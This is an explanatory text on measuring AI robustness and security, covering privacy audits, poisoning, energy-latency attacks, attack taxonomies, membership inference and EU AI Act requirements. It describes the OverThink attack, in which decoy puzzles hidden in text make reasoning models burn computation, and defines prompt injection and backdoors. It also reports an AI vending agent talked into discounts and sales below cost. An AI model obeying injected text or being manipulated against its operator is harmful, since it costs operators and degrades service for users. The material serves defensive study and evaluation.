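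Testers can find a lower bound on leakage with a privacy audit, in which they add distinctive artificial records, called canaries, to the training data and try to detect them. If a test finds 20 per cent of the canaries with 1 per cent false alarms, ε must be at least ln(20/1), or about 3, apart from sampling error. A proof gives an upper bound, so the two together bracket the true leakage. Attack searches and certificates bracket robust accuracy in a similar way, except that the attacks give the upper bound and the certificates the lower one.

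Differential privacy also limits the effect of poisoning, since a planted example is a changed record. Changing ten records can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^(10ε). With ε = 0.1, an outcome that had a 1 per cent chance without the poison has at most a 2.7 per cent chance with it. With ε = 1 and 250 planted documents, a number that Souly and colleagues tested on language models, the factor is e²⁵⁰, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on the attack.

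The guarantee doesn't cover everything an owner might want to keep secret. NIST cites failed attempts to use it against property inference. In this kind of attack, the attacker learns something about the whole training set, such as the share of records from one ethnic group, which barely depends on any single person.

Kato and colleagues list differential privacy as a defence against model extraction, but NIST states that it does not guarantee protection against such attacks. NIST is right about the guarantee, because a competitor can copy even a network that was trained only on public pictures and has no private records to leak.

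### Correct answers that arrive too late

An availability claim states a limit on response time, energy use or cost. Operators commonly report the share of time a service is running and a high percentile of its response times, such as the time within which it answers 99 per cent of requests. A service that runs 99.9 per cent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. These figures describe ordinary traffic, so for a worst-case claim the tester has to search for inputs that slow the system down, just as an adversarial attack searches for inputs that the model mislabels.

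The traffic-sign classifier does the same additions and multiplications for every picture, so no single picture can slow it down much. The system around it is easier to slow down, because the number of pictures can vary. Suppose the program that finds signs in the camera's view normally passes two signs to the classifier, which needs 5 milliseconds for each. A poster covered with 200 small signs would take the classifier a second to process, even if it labelled every one correctly.

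Language models are more vulnerable because they run the whole network again for each token they generate. NIST uses the term energy-latency attacks for inputs that exploit such differences, and notes that the attacker only needs to be able to send queries.

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) measured one such attack in *OverThink*. They hid decoy puzzles in text that a reasoning model would read while answering a user's question. The model used much of its hidden reasoning on the puzzles but still gave an answer that fitted the question. The largest slowdowns they found on two sets of questions were 18-fold and 46-fold. At 50 tokens a second, 500 tokens of reasoning would take 10 seconds, and 46 times as many would take nearly eight minutes.

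Accuracy tests would not detect this attack. The user may notice only a delay, while the company that runs the model pays for the extra computing.

A few slow requests can also delay other users. Suppose ordinary requests use 60 per cent of a server's capacity. If 1 per cent of them need 46 times as much computation, the average computation per request rises by 45 per cent and the load rises to 87 per cent of capacity. If 2 per cent do, the load reaches 114 per cent, and the queue grows for as long as the attack lasts.

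Kato and colleagues recommend limiting the number of tokens, which caps the computation each request can use but also cuts short the long answers that some legitimate questions need. Operators should measure the share of requests that get a correct answer before the deadline, because a program that instantly answers "stop" to every picture would meet any limit on response time.

### Where different authors file the same attack

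NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. For predictive AI, which includes classifiers, the main goals are an availability breakdown, an integrity violation and a privacy compromise. NIST uses "privacy" for both the secrecy of the model and the protection of people in the training data. For generative AI, NIST adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions, for example to obtain forbidden instructions. The same technique can serve several goals, so NIST lists prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the developer's instructions, under all four.

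The table compares this scheme with two others. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on language models and the agents built on them.

| Attack | NIST | Kato and colleagues | Villa and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoning that lowers accuracy everywhere | Availability | Integrity and availability | Integrity and availability |
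| Backdoor | Integrity; also privacy for generative AI | Integrity and availability | Integrity |
| Getting a chatbot to give forbidden answers | Misuse | Integrity | Integrity |
| Membership inference | Privacy | Confidentiality | Confidentiality |
| Exhausting the computing resources | Availability | Availability | Not listed separately |

The schemes agree on how to classify membership inference and, where they cover them, attacks that exhaust resources. They differ most on attacks that make a model generally worse. NIST classes these as attacks on availability because it defines availability as users having "timely and reliable access" to the service. Users can't rely on a classifier that is wrong most of the time, even if it responds promptly.

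This use of "availability" comes partly from spam filters. NIST describes an early attack in which the attackers sent spam full of words from ordinary e-mail. After learning from these messages, the filter began to block legitimate mail, so users lost access to it. *Security Matters* (2018) distinguishes integrity attacks from availability attacks by the errors they cause. An integrity attack gets harmful items through (false negatives), while an availability attack causes both false negatives and false positives until the system is unusable.

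Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modification, so they class sabotage, their term for deliberately making a model less capable, as an integrity attack. They use availability only for working infrastructure and little downtime. Kato and colleagues list poisoning twice, once for the corrupted model and once for the loss of service that follows.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats integrity and availability as one risk area, which avoids having to choose between them. It even counts a system as unavailable if it keeps learning in use and loses its original quality. This is a very broad use of the word, because a drop in accuracy from 96 to 94 per cent would hardly make the sign classifier unavailable.

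The disagreement matters little if testers state the target. If poisoning lowers the classifier's accuracy from 96 to 20 per cent, accuracy has fallen by 76 percentage points however the attack is classified. If the maker notices and switches the classifier off, drivers also lose the service, and testers can measure that loss in hours of downtime. Microsoft's chatbot Tay went through both stages in 2016, when users taught it to misbehave in less than a day and the company took it offline.

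Letting a network abstain can replace integrity errors with lost availability. An integrity error can also cause a loss of availability. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* gives the example of inputs that make a self-driving car stop at once. The car's vision system makes an integrity error, and the stopped car blocks the motorway.

### One game for all three aims

Cryptographers usually define security as a game that an attacker should be unable to win. Villa and colleagues apply this idea to AI. They use a predicate φ, a yes-or-no condition that is true if the result is acceptable for the given prompt and context. In outline, the game runs as follows:

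1. Fix the attacker's powers, such as seeing the weights, changing training data or adding text to the context.
2. Train the model, letting the attacker interfere as far as those powers allow.
3. Let the attacker choose a prompt, and run the model on it.
4. The attacker wins if φ is false, unless the win is trivial.

A win is trivial if, for example, the attacker controlled all the training data, taught the model that elephants can fly and then asked about elephants. If the system gives an acceptable result with probability p when nobody attacks it, then

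advantage = Pr[the attacker wins] − (1 − p)

If a system fails 4 per cent of the time without an attacker and 10 per cent of the time with one, the attacker's advantage is 6 percentage points. The system is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has an advantage above a chosen limit. Security in this sense is a robustness claim in which the target is the chance of an acceptable result, the attacker's powers set the domain, and the limit is the tolerance.

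The difficulty is φ, which Villa and colleagues acknowledge nobody can program, since it must determine what is correct, useful and harmless. They intend φ to cover confidentiality, integrity and availability together, but it depends only on the prompt, the context and the result. A correct answer that takes eight minutes therefore satisfies φ as well as one that takes ten seconds. To cover slowdown attacks, φ would also have to depend on the response time or the cost.

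Membership inference doesn't fit well either, because the attacker learns from the model's confidence in answers that are all acceptable. For this attack, the paper uses a separate game. The attacker prepares a training set and two versions of one record, a coin toss decides which version goes in, and the attacker has to guess which it was after seeing the model. Suppose no attacker can guess correctly with a probability above ½ + a. Villa and colleagues prove that a two-class classifier trained on n examples then has an accuracy of at most

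½ + n · a

The proof starts with a correctly labelled set of stop and yield signs and swaps the labels one at a time until, after n swaps, every label is wrong. A network trained on the correct labels has accuracy c. If the training procedure does not depend on the names of the classes, a network trained on the swapped labels gives the wrong name with probability c and the right one with probability 1 − c. The n swaps together therefore lower the chance of the right name by 2c − 1. Each swap can lower it by at most 2a, because otherwise an attacker could detect the swap too easily. So 2c − 1 ≤ 2na, which gives the bound.

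Villa and colleagues conclude that confidentiality of training data conflicts fundamentally with usefulness. This holds for the standard they borrow from cryptography, where the attacker's advantage over chance, a, must be negligible. With 40,000 pictures and a = 1/1,000,000, accuracy can't exceed 54 per cent. But once a reaches 1/80,000, the bound is 100 per cent and no longer limits accuracy. Under differential privacy with ε = 1, the attacker can guess correctly up to 73 per cent of the time, so a can be as high as 0.23. The bound then doesn't limit accuracy even for three pictures, so it doesn't rule out a classifier that is both accurate and private in this weaker sense.

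The proof also assumes that the network learns everything about the two classes from the private data. A network that has already learned to recognize stop signs from public pictures wouldn't start labeling them "yield" because someone swapped the names in a private collection. Villa and colleagues similarly recommend keeping private data out of the general training set or restricting access to a model trained on it.

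### Losses without instability

Banerjee and Aarne give the theft of weights as their example of a threat to confidentiality. If an intruder uses a stolen password to copy the classifier's weights, the network still computes the same function, with the same margins, certificates and accuracy. Neither more stable outputs nor differential privacy in training would have prevented the theft.

Any security requirement can be forced into the four-part form, including protection against this theft. The target would be the list of people who hold the weights, the modifier the intruder's actions, and the tolerance zero. But no measurement on the network would help to test whether the requirement is met. The relevant evidence would be access logs, attempted break-ins by hired testers and the strength of the encryption. NIST similarly covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of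 machine learning and leaves attacks on the surrounding platforms to ordinary cybersecurity.

Robustness is linked to confidentiality in membership inference, but the link is much weaker for theft. Membership inference works because changing one training record changes the trained network, and differential privacy limits this instability. Attacks on availability also vary in how much they relate to robustness. A puzzle that makes a model do many times more work exploits how its computation responds to its input, while cutting the power to the data centre stops any network, however stable it is.

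Many robustness claims do not involve attackers. Lin and colleagues define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks that preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability, and they assign accidents to AI safety. By this definition, a weight changed by a random memory fault is a safety problem, while the same change made by a Rowhammer attack is a security problem. The damaged network behaves identically in both cases, so a tester can measure the effect of that flipped bit once. The probability of the flip differs, however, because an attacker aims for the most harmful bit.

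### Adversarial training and membership leakage

Improving one kind of stability can worsen another. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested whether networks trained to resist input attacks leak more about their training data. It compared ordinary training with six defences against input changes measured in the L∞ norm. Three are forms of adversarial training, and three use provable bounds on the worst case.

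All six made membership inference more successful. The table gives the largest increase in the attacker's advantage that they report for each collection.

| Pictures | Advantage compared with ordinary training |
| --- | --- |
| Yale Face (faces) | Up to 4.5 times |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Up to 3.5 times |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Up to 2 times |

An advantage can't exceed 100 points, so a 4.5-fold increase means the ordinary network's advantage was at most about 22 points. The ratios alone don't show how many people an attacker could identify.

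Song and colleagues attribute the result to how these defences work. The developer wants the label to be stable around every picture but can enforce this only around the training pictures. Each training picture then shapes the network's output over a ball around it instead of at a single point, so it has a larger effect on the trained network.

Two CIFAR-10 networks in the paper show the effect. The ordinary one was 100 per cent accurate on training pictures and 95 per cent on test pictures, while the robust one scored 99 and 87 per cent. An attacker who guesses that a picture was in the training set whenever the network labels it correctly therefore has an advantage of 5 percentage points against the ordinary network and 12 against the robust one.

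Song and colleagues also designed attacks for robust networks. In one, the attacker perturbs the picture before checking the network's confidence. This works because of robust overfitting, in which the network resists perturbations better on training pictures than on new ones. If 90 per cent of training pictures keep the correct label when perturbed but only 50 per cent of new ones do, an attacker who answers "member" whenever the label stays correct has an advantage of 40 percentage points.

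This explanation suggests that the leak comes from overfitting and not from robustness itself. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) supports that reading. It identifies settings where robust training overfits more than ordinary training, as in the 2019 experiments, and others where it overfits less, depending partly on the amount of training data. The paper concludes that a developer doesn't always have to give up privacy to gain robustness.

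The two guarantees are also closely related mathematically. Lecuyer and colleagues, whom NIST credits with proposing randomised smoothing, derived their certificate from differential privacy by treating a change to the picture like a change to a record. Suppose noise ensures that no permitted change to a picture alters the probability of any label by more than a factor of e. The probability of "stop" can then fall by at most a factor of e, and that of "yield" can rise by at most the same factor. "Stop" therefore stays ahead if it starts out more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "yield", for example with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent.

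Each guarantee is still limited to what its noise hides, so adding noise to a picture when the network is in use doesn't conceal who contributed to the training data, and adding noise during training doesn't stop a sticker from changing the network's label. After making a network more resistant to input attacks, a developer therefore needs to repeat the membership test on the new network, using a low false-alarm rate and attacks that perturb the pictures.

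## How standards and law define robustness

A developer may have to convince a regulator that a classifier's measured robustness is good enough. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 requires this for high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses such as university admissions or credit scoring.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

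Under Article 15, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently in these respects throughout their life cycle. The full text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, has separate paragraphs for accidents and attacks:

- Paragraph 4 covers "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to them, and providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must also limit the risk that biased outputs become later inputs.
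- Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws".

Neither paragraph contains a norm, a radius or a tolerance. The Act leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the European Commission is supposed to encourage.

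Which paragraph applies depends on intent. A sticker placed on a stop sign to mislead cars falls under paragraph 5. If a football fan puts a club sticker in the same place with no such aim, paragraph 4 presumably applies, even though the camera takes the same picture and the network makes the same mistake.

### Dates and exceptions

No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. It did not change the wording of Article 15.

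| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive uses (Annex III of the Act) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and their makers may keep selling new units of the same model. A fragile system could therefore stay on sale for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

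The amendment also adds to the AI Act a rule already in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. A high-risk system that is covered by that law and meets certain of its conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Its provider must still meet the article's robustness requirements.

Article 15 does not apply directly to a traffic-sign classifier that is a safety component of a car. Annex I, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, includes the EU's approval rules for motor vehicles. Most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply to AI systems covered by these rules. Instead, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle laws, so Article 15 may affect a car maker's duties only indirectly.

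### Matching legal and technical terms

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, match the legal terms to terms from machine learning. They link robustness in paragraph 4 to non-adversarial robustness, which concerns noise and distribution shift, and cybersecurity in paragraph 5 to adversarial robustness. They offer this mapping as a simple aid to understanding, but cybersecurity in the Act also covers other threats, such as the theft of a model's weights.

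EU documents have not always separated robustness from cybersecurity this way. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds included resistance to attack in "technical robustness", and the Commission first assigned it to cybersecurity in its 2021 draft of the Act. One of the Act's introductory recitals still uses the older meaning. The EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act adds to the confusion because it covers both accidental and deliberate threats, yet a certificate under it can count as evidence of cybersecurity under Article 15.

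The required level of robustness is also unclear, since "appropriate" sounds less demanding than "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues read the second phrase as explaining the first, so that the level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, providers may balance robustness against other requirements, and some risk may remain. This seems the only workable reading, because "as resilient as possible", taken literally, would require developers to give up any amount of ordinary accuracy for a tiny gain in robustness.

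For attacks, the Act requires systems only to be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for accidents is slightly stricter, perhaps because providers have more control over accidental causes than over attackers. That explanation fits software errors better than conditions such as fog, which providers can't control.

The Act doesn't define "consistently" either. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance in accuracy or robustness over time could count as consistent performance. If one classifier is 95 per cent accurate in each of three months and another scores 97, 97 and 91 per cent, both average 95, but only the first is consistent in this sense. A classifier that scores 60 per cent every month is just as consistent, so a limit on variance would also need a minimum accuracy.

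Another gap is that the Act regulates whole systems, while researchers mostly test models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component and combine the results. But component scores don't determine how well the system works. Suppose the classifier and the program that finds signs each succeed on 95 per cent of foggy pictures when tested alone. Even if neither affects the other's work, the two together could succeed on anything from 90 to 95 per cent, depending on how often they fail on the same pictures. If the program that finds signs crops them badly in fog, the figure could be lower still. Providers therefore need to test the whole system as well.

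Nolte and colleagues also find several smaller gaps:

- The rule on feedback applies only to systems that keep learning. A fixed model can also change the data it later receives, as when film recommendations alter viewers' tastes.
- Paragraph 4 requires organisational measures, but paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions.
- "Model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning.
- The Act requires cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, such as large language models, but sets no robustness requirement for them. The gap matters less when such a model is part of a high-risk system, because Article 15 then applies to that system.

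### AI agents

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) ask whether the Act's terms suit AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. They treat accuracy, consistency and robustness as the Act's proxies for reliable performance, and find that all three suit agents poorly, though robustness fits best.

The main example is an agent that Anthropic put in charge of an office vending machine. It repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console.

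The division between accidents and attacks is hard to apply here. The agent sold cubes at a loss without being attacked. Employees deliberately talked it into discounts, but they were its customers, so it is doubtful whether they were "unauthorised third parties" exploiting a vulnerability. Article 15 would probably not apply to the vending machine anyway, because an agent is high-risk only if it is part of a regulated product or has one of the listed uses.

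### European standards still in preparation

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing technical detail. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to cover ten areas, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate items. The original deadline was 30 April 2025. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission will check each published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, have it listed in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows a listed standard, authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

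To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on drafts that receive a positive response in a public enquiry, but the robustness standard is still at an early stage. In May 2026, the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute still listed a combined draft on accuracy and robustness (ISS, *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*). The German institute's entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, now lists two separate projects, EN 18229-4 for accuracy and EN 18229-5 for robustness, which both began on 4 August 2026.

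Work on cybersecurity is further along. The draft standard, prEN 18282, went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards. DIN says it contains objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves a given security goal. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a quality management standard, EN 18286, as published, but it concerns the provider's organisation more than a network's behaviour.

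Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help providers work out whether a system is high-risk, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements. For now, a provider preparing for 2027 therefore has to choose and defend its own robustness thresholds.

### Robustness in other schemes

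The international standard ISO/IEC 25059 arranges the qualities of an AI system in a hierarchy. Robustness falls under reliability in that hierarchy, according to the draft third part of ISO's series on neural networks. The standard uses the term "functional correctness" for what engineers usually call performance.

The AI Risk Management Framework of the US agency NIST is voluntary. Owotogbe and colleagues note that its characteristics of trustworthy AI include validity and reliability, safety, and security and resilience. NIST discusses stable performance under changing circumstances as part of validity and reliability, and resistance to attack as part of security and resilience, rather than giving robustness a separate heading.

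The schemes therefore file the same tests under different names:

| Scheme | Classifier tested in fog | Classifier tested against a vandal's stickers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, as Nolte and colleagues interpret it | Robustness | Cybersecurity |
| Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Robustness | Robustness |
| NIST framework | Validity and reliability | Security and resilience |

The ISO draft counts adversarial robustness as part of in-domain robustness, which concerns unusual conditions within a system's intended use. A robustness certificate could therefore cover attacks under one scheme but not another, so a buyer needs to see the list of tests.

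### From first plans to retirement

The draft third part, ISO/IEC 24029-3, dates from 8 December 2025. ISO members' voting on it had closed by 28 April 2026, and ISO lists it as still under development. It describes how to assess robustness at seven stages of a system's life:

1. At inception, the developers specify their robustness objectives, the measures they will use and the perturbations the system should withstand. For a car, they might break its surroundings down into weather, lighting and road conditions. They also set the thresholds.
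2. During design and development, they describe the data, including its expected ranges, gaps and noise. If they discover a new risk, such as glare from a low sun, they set a threshold for it.
3. During verification and validation, they test each part of the intended domain against its threshold. They test perturbations separately where possible, and then in combination.
4. At deployment, they check whether new hardware or arithmetic has changed the results.
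5. In operation, they regularly collect fresh data and apply the same thresholds, more often if the risks are high.
6. At re-evaluation, they repeat the earlier assessments and record how the network and its surroundings have changed.
7. At retirement, they make a final assessment that can help the designers of the next system.

If a network keeps learning in use, its developers must test it on both old and new data. Otherwise, a classifier that learns a new design of stop sign might forget the old one without anyone noticing.

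Keeping the same thresholds gives "consistent performance" a testable meaning. Suppose the threshold is 94 per cent and a classifier scores 96, 95 and 93 per cent in three successive years. Comparing each result only with the previous year's shows small declines of 1 and 2 points, while comparing each with the original threshold shows that the classifier fails in the third year.

Following the procedure would not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard.

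### Robustness audits

A tester measures how a system behaves under certain conditions, while an auditor judges whether all the available evidence supports a particular claim. That evidence can include test results, logs, training records and monitoring after deployment.

The checks an auditor can make depend on their access to the system. An auditor who can only submit pictures and see the labels can repeat a test of how the network handles fog, but needs the network's weights to check a proof that no small change to a picture alters its label. The auditor also needs the developer's records to find out whether test pictures were in the training data.

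Owotogbe and colleagues drew up 43 requirements for such audits from 74 records, selected from the 2,890 they found in the research literature. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate every requirement, which produced 5,504 ratings and 586 substantial comments. About 81 per cent of the ratings expressed agreement or strong agreement, and the researchers classed 41 of the 43 requirements as strongly supported.

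The comments led them to add a 44th requirement, on external components and suppliers, which the practitioners did not rate. It addresses a weakness in audits of single models. If a car maker buys its sign-finding program from another company, an update to that program may crop pictures differently, and the classifier's accuracy could fall even though its weights have not changed.

Nobody has yet tested the list in real audits. Practitioners in the survey considered the requirements relevant and practical, which is useful for designing an audit. But their agreement is weak evidence that an auditor who followed the requirements would detect a fragile system, because people can easily agree with a sensible-sounding requirement that makes no difference in practice. A better test would give auditors systems with known faults and compare how many faults they found with and without the list.

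### A testable claim for the traffic-sign classifier

"The classifier is robust in bad weather" is too vague to test. A more precise claim would be that version 4 of the classifier, running in the car, correctly labels at least 95 per cent of stop signs in daytime fog with visibility down to 100 metres. The next table completes the claim with invented details and shows why each part is needed.

| Part | Content | Problem if it is missing |
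| --- | --- | --- |
| System | Version 4 with 8-bit weights, on the car's own chip, using pictures cropped by the car's sign finder | Someone may test a different version, or use pictures cropped by hand |
| Change | Natural fog in daylight, with signs 10 to 40 metres away | One tester may try fog and another snow |
| Range | Visibility of 400 to 1,000 metres, 200 to 400 metres, and 100 to 200 metres | The developer can dismiss any failure by saying the fog was too dense |
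| Measure | The share of stop signs labelled "stop" | High accuracy on common signs can hide failures on stop signs |
| Threshold | At least 95 per cent in each band of visibility | No result would count as a failure |
| Evidence | 1,000 photographs per band, each of a different sign, with no places from the training data | Nobody knows whether the claim is true |

A robustness claim must specify a system, change, range, measure and threshold to be testable. If any of these is missing, people can disagree about what would refute the claim. A claim that specifies all five but has no evidence can be tested, but there is no reason yet to believe it.

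The developer also has to decide how many errors to allow. With 1,000 photographs in a band, a classifier with a true error rate of 5 per cent makes about 50 errors on average, but may make fewer by luck. The chance that it makes 38 or fewer is below 5 per cent, so allowing at most 38 errors gives roughly 95 per cent confidence that a passing classifier meets the threshold. The photographs have to show different signs because 1,000 video frames of the same ten signs would contain far less information.

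Suppose the classifier makes 12 errors in the lightest fog, 25 in the middle band and 61 in the densest. It passes in the first two bands and fails in the third. The overall error rate is 98 in 3,000, or 3.3 per cent, so a claim about average accuracy in fog would hide the failure.

The developer could restrict the claim to visibility above 200 metres, but would then have to test separately whether the car hands control to the driver in denser fog.

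A claim about vandals' stickers would need a different range, such as any sticker that covers at most 5 per cent of the sign's face. It would also need different evidence. Testing 1,000 random stickers, or even searching thoroughly for one that causes an error, could refute the claim but not establish it, so the developer would need a proof that covers every permitted sticker.
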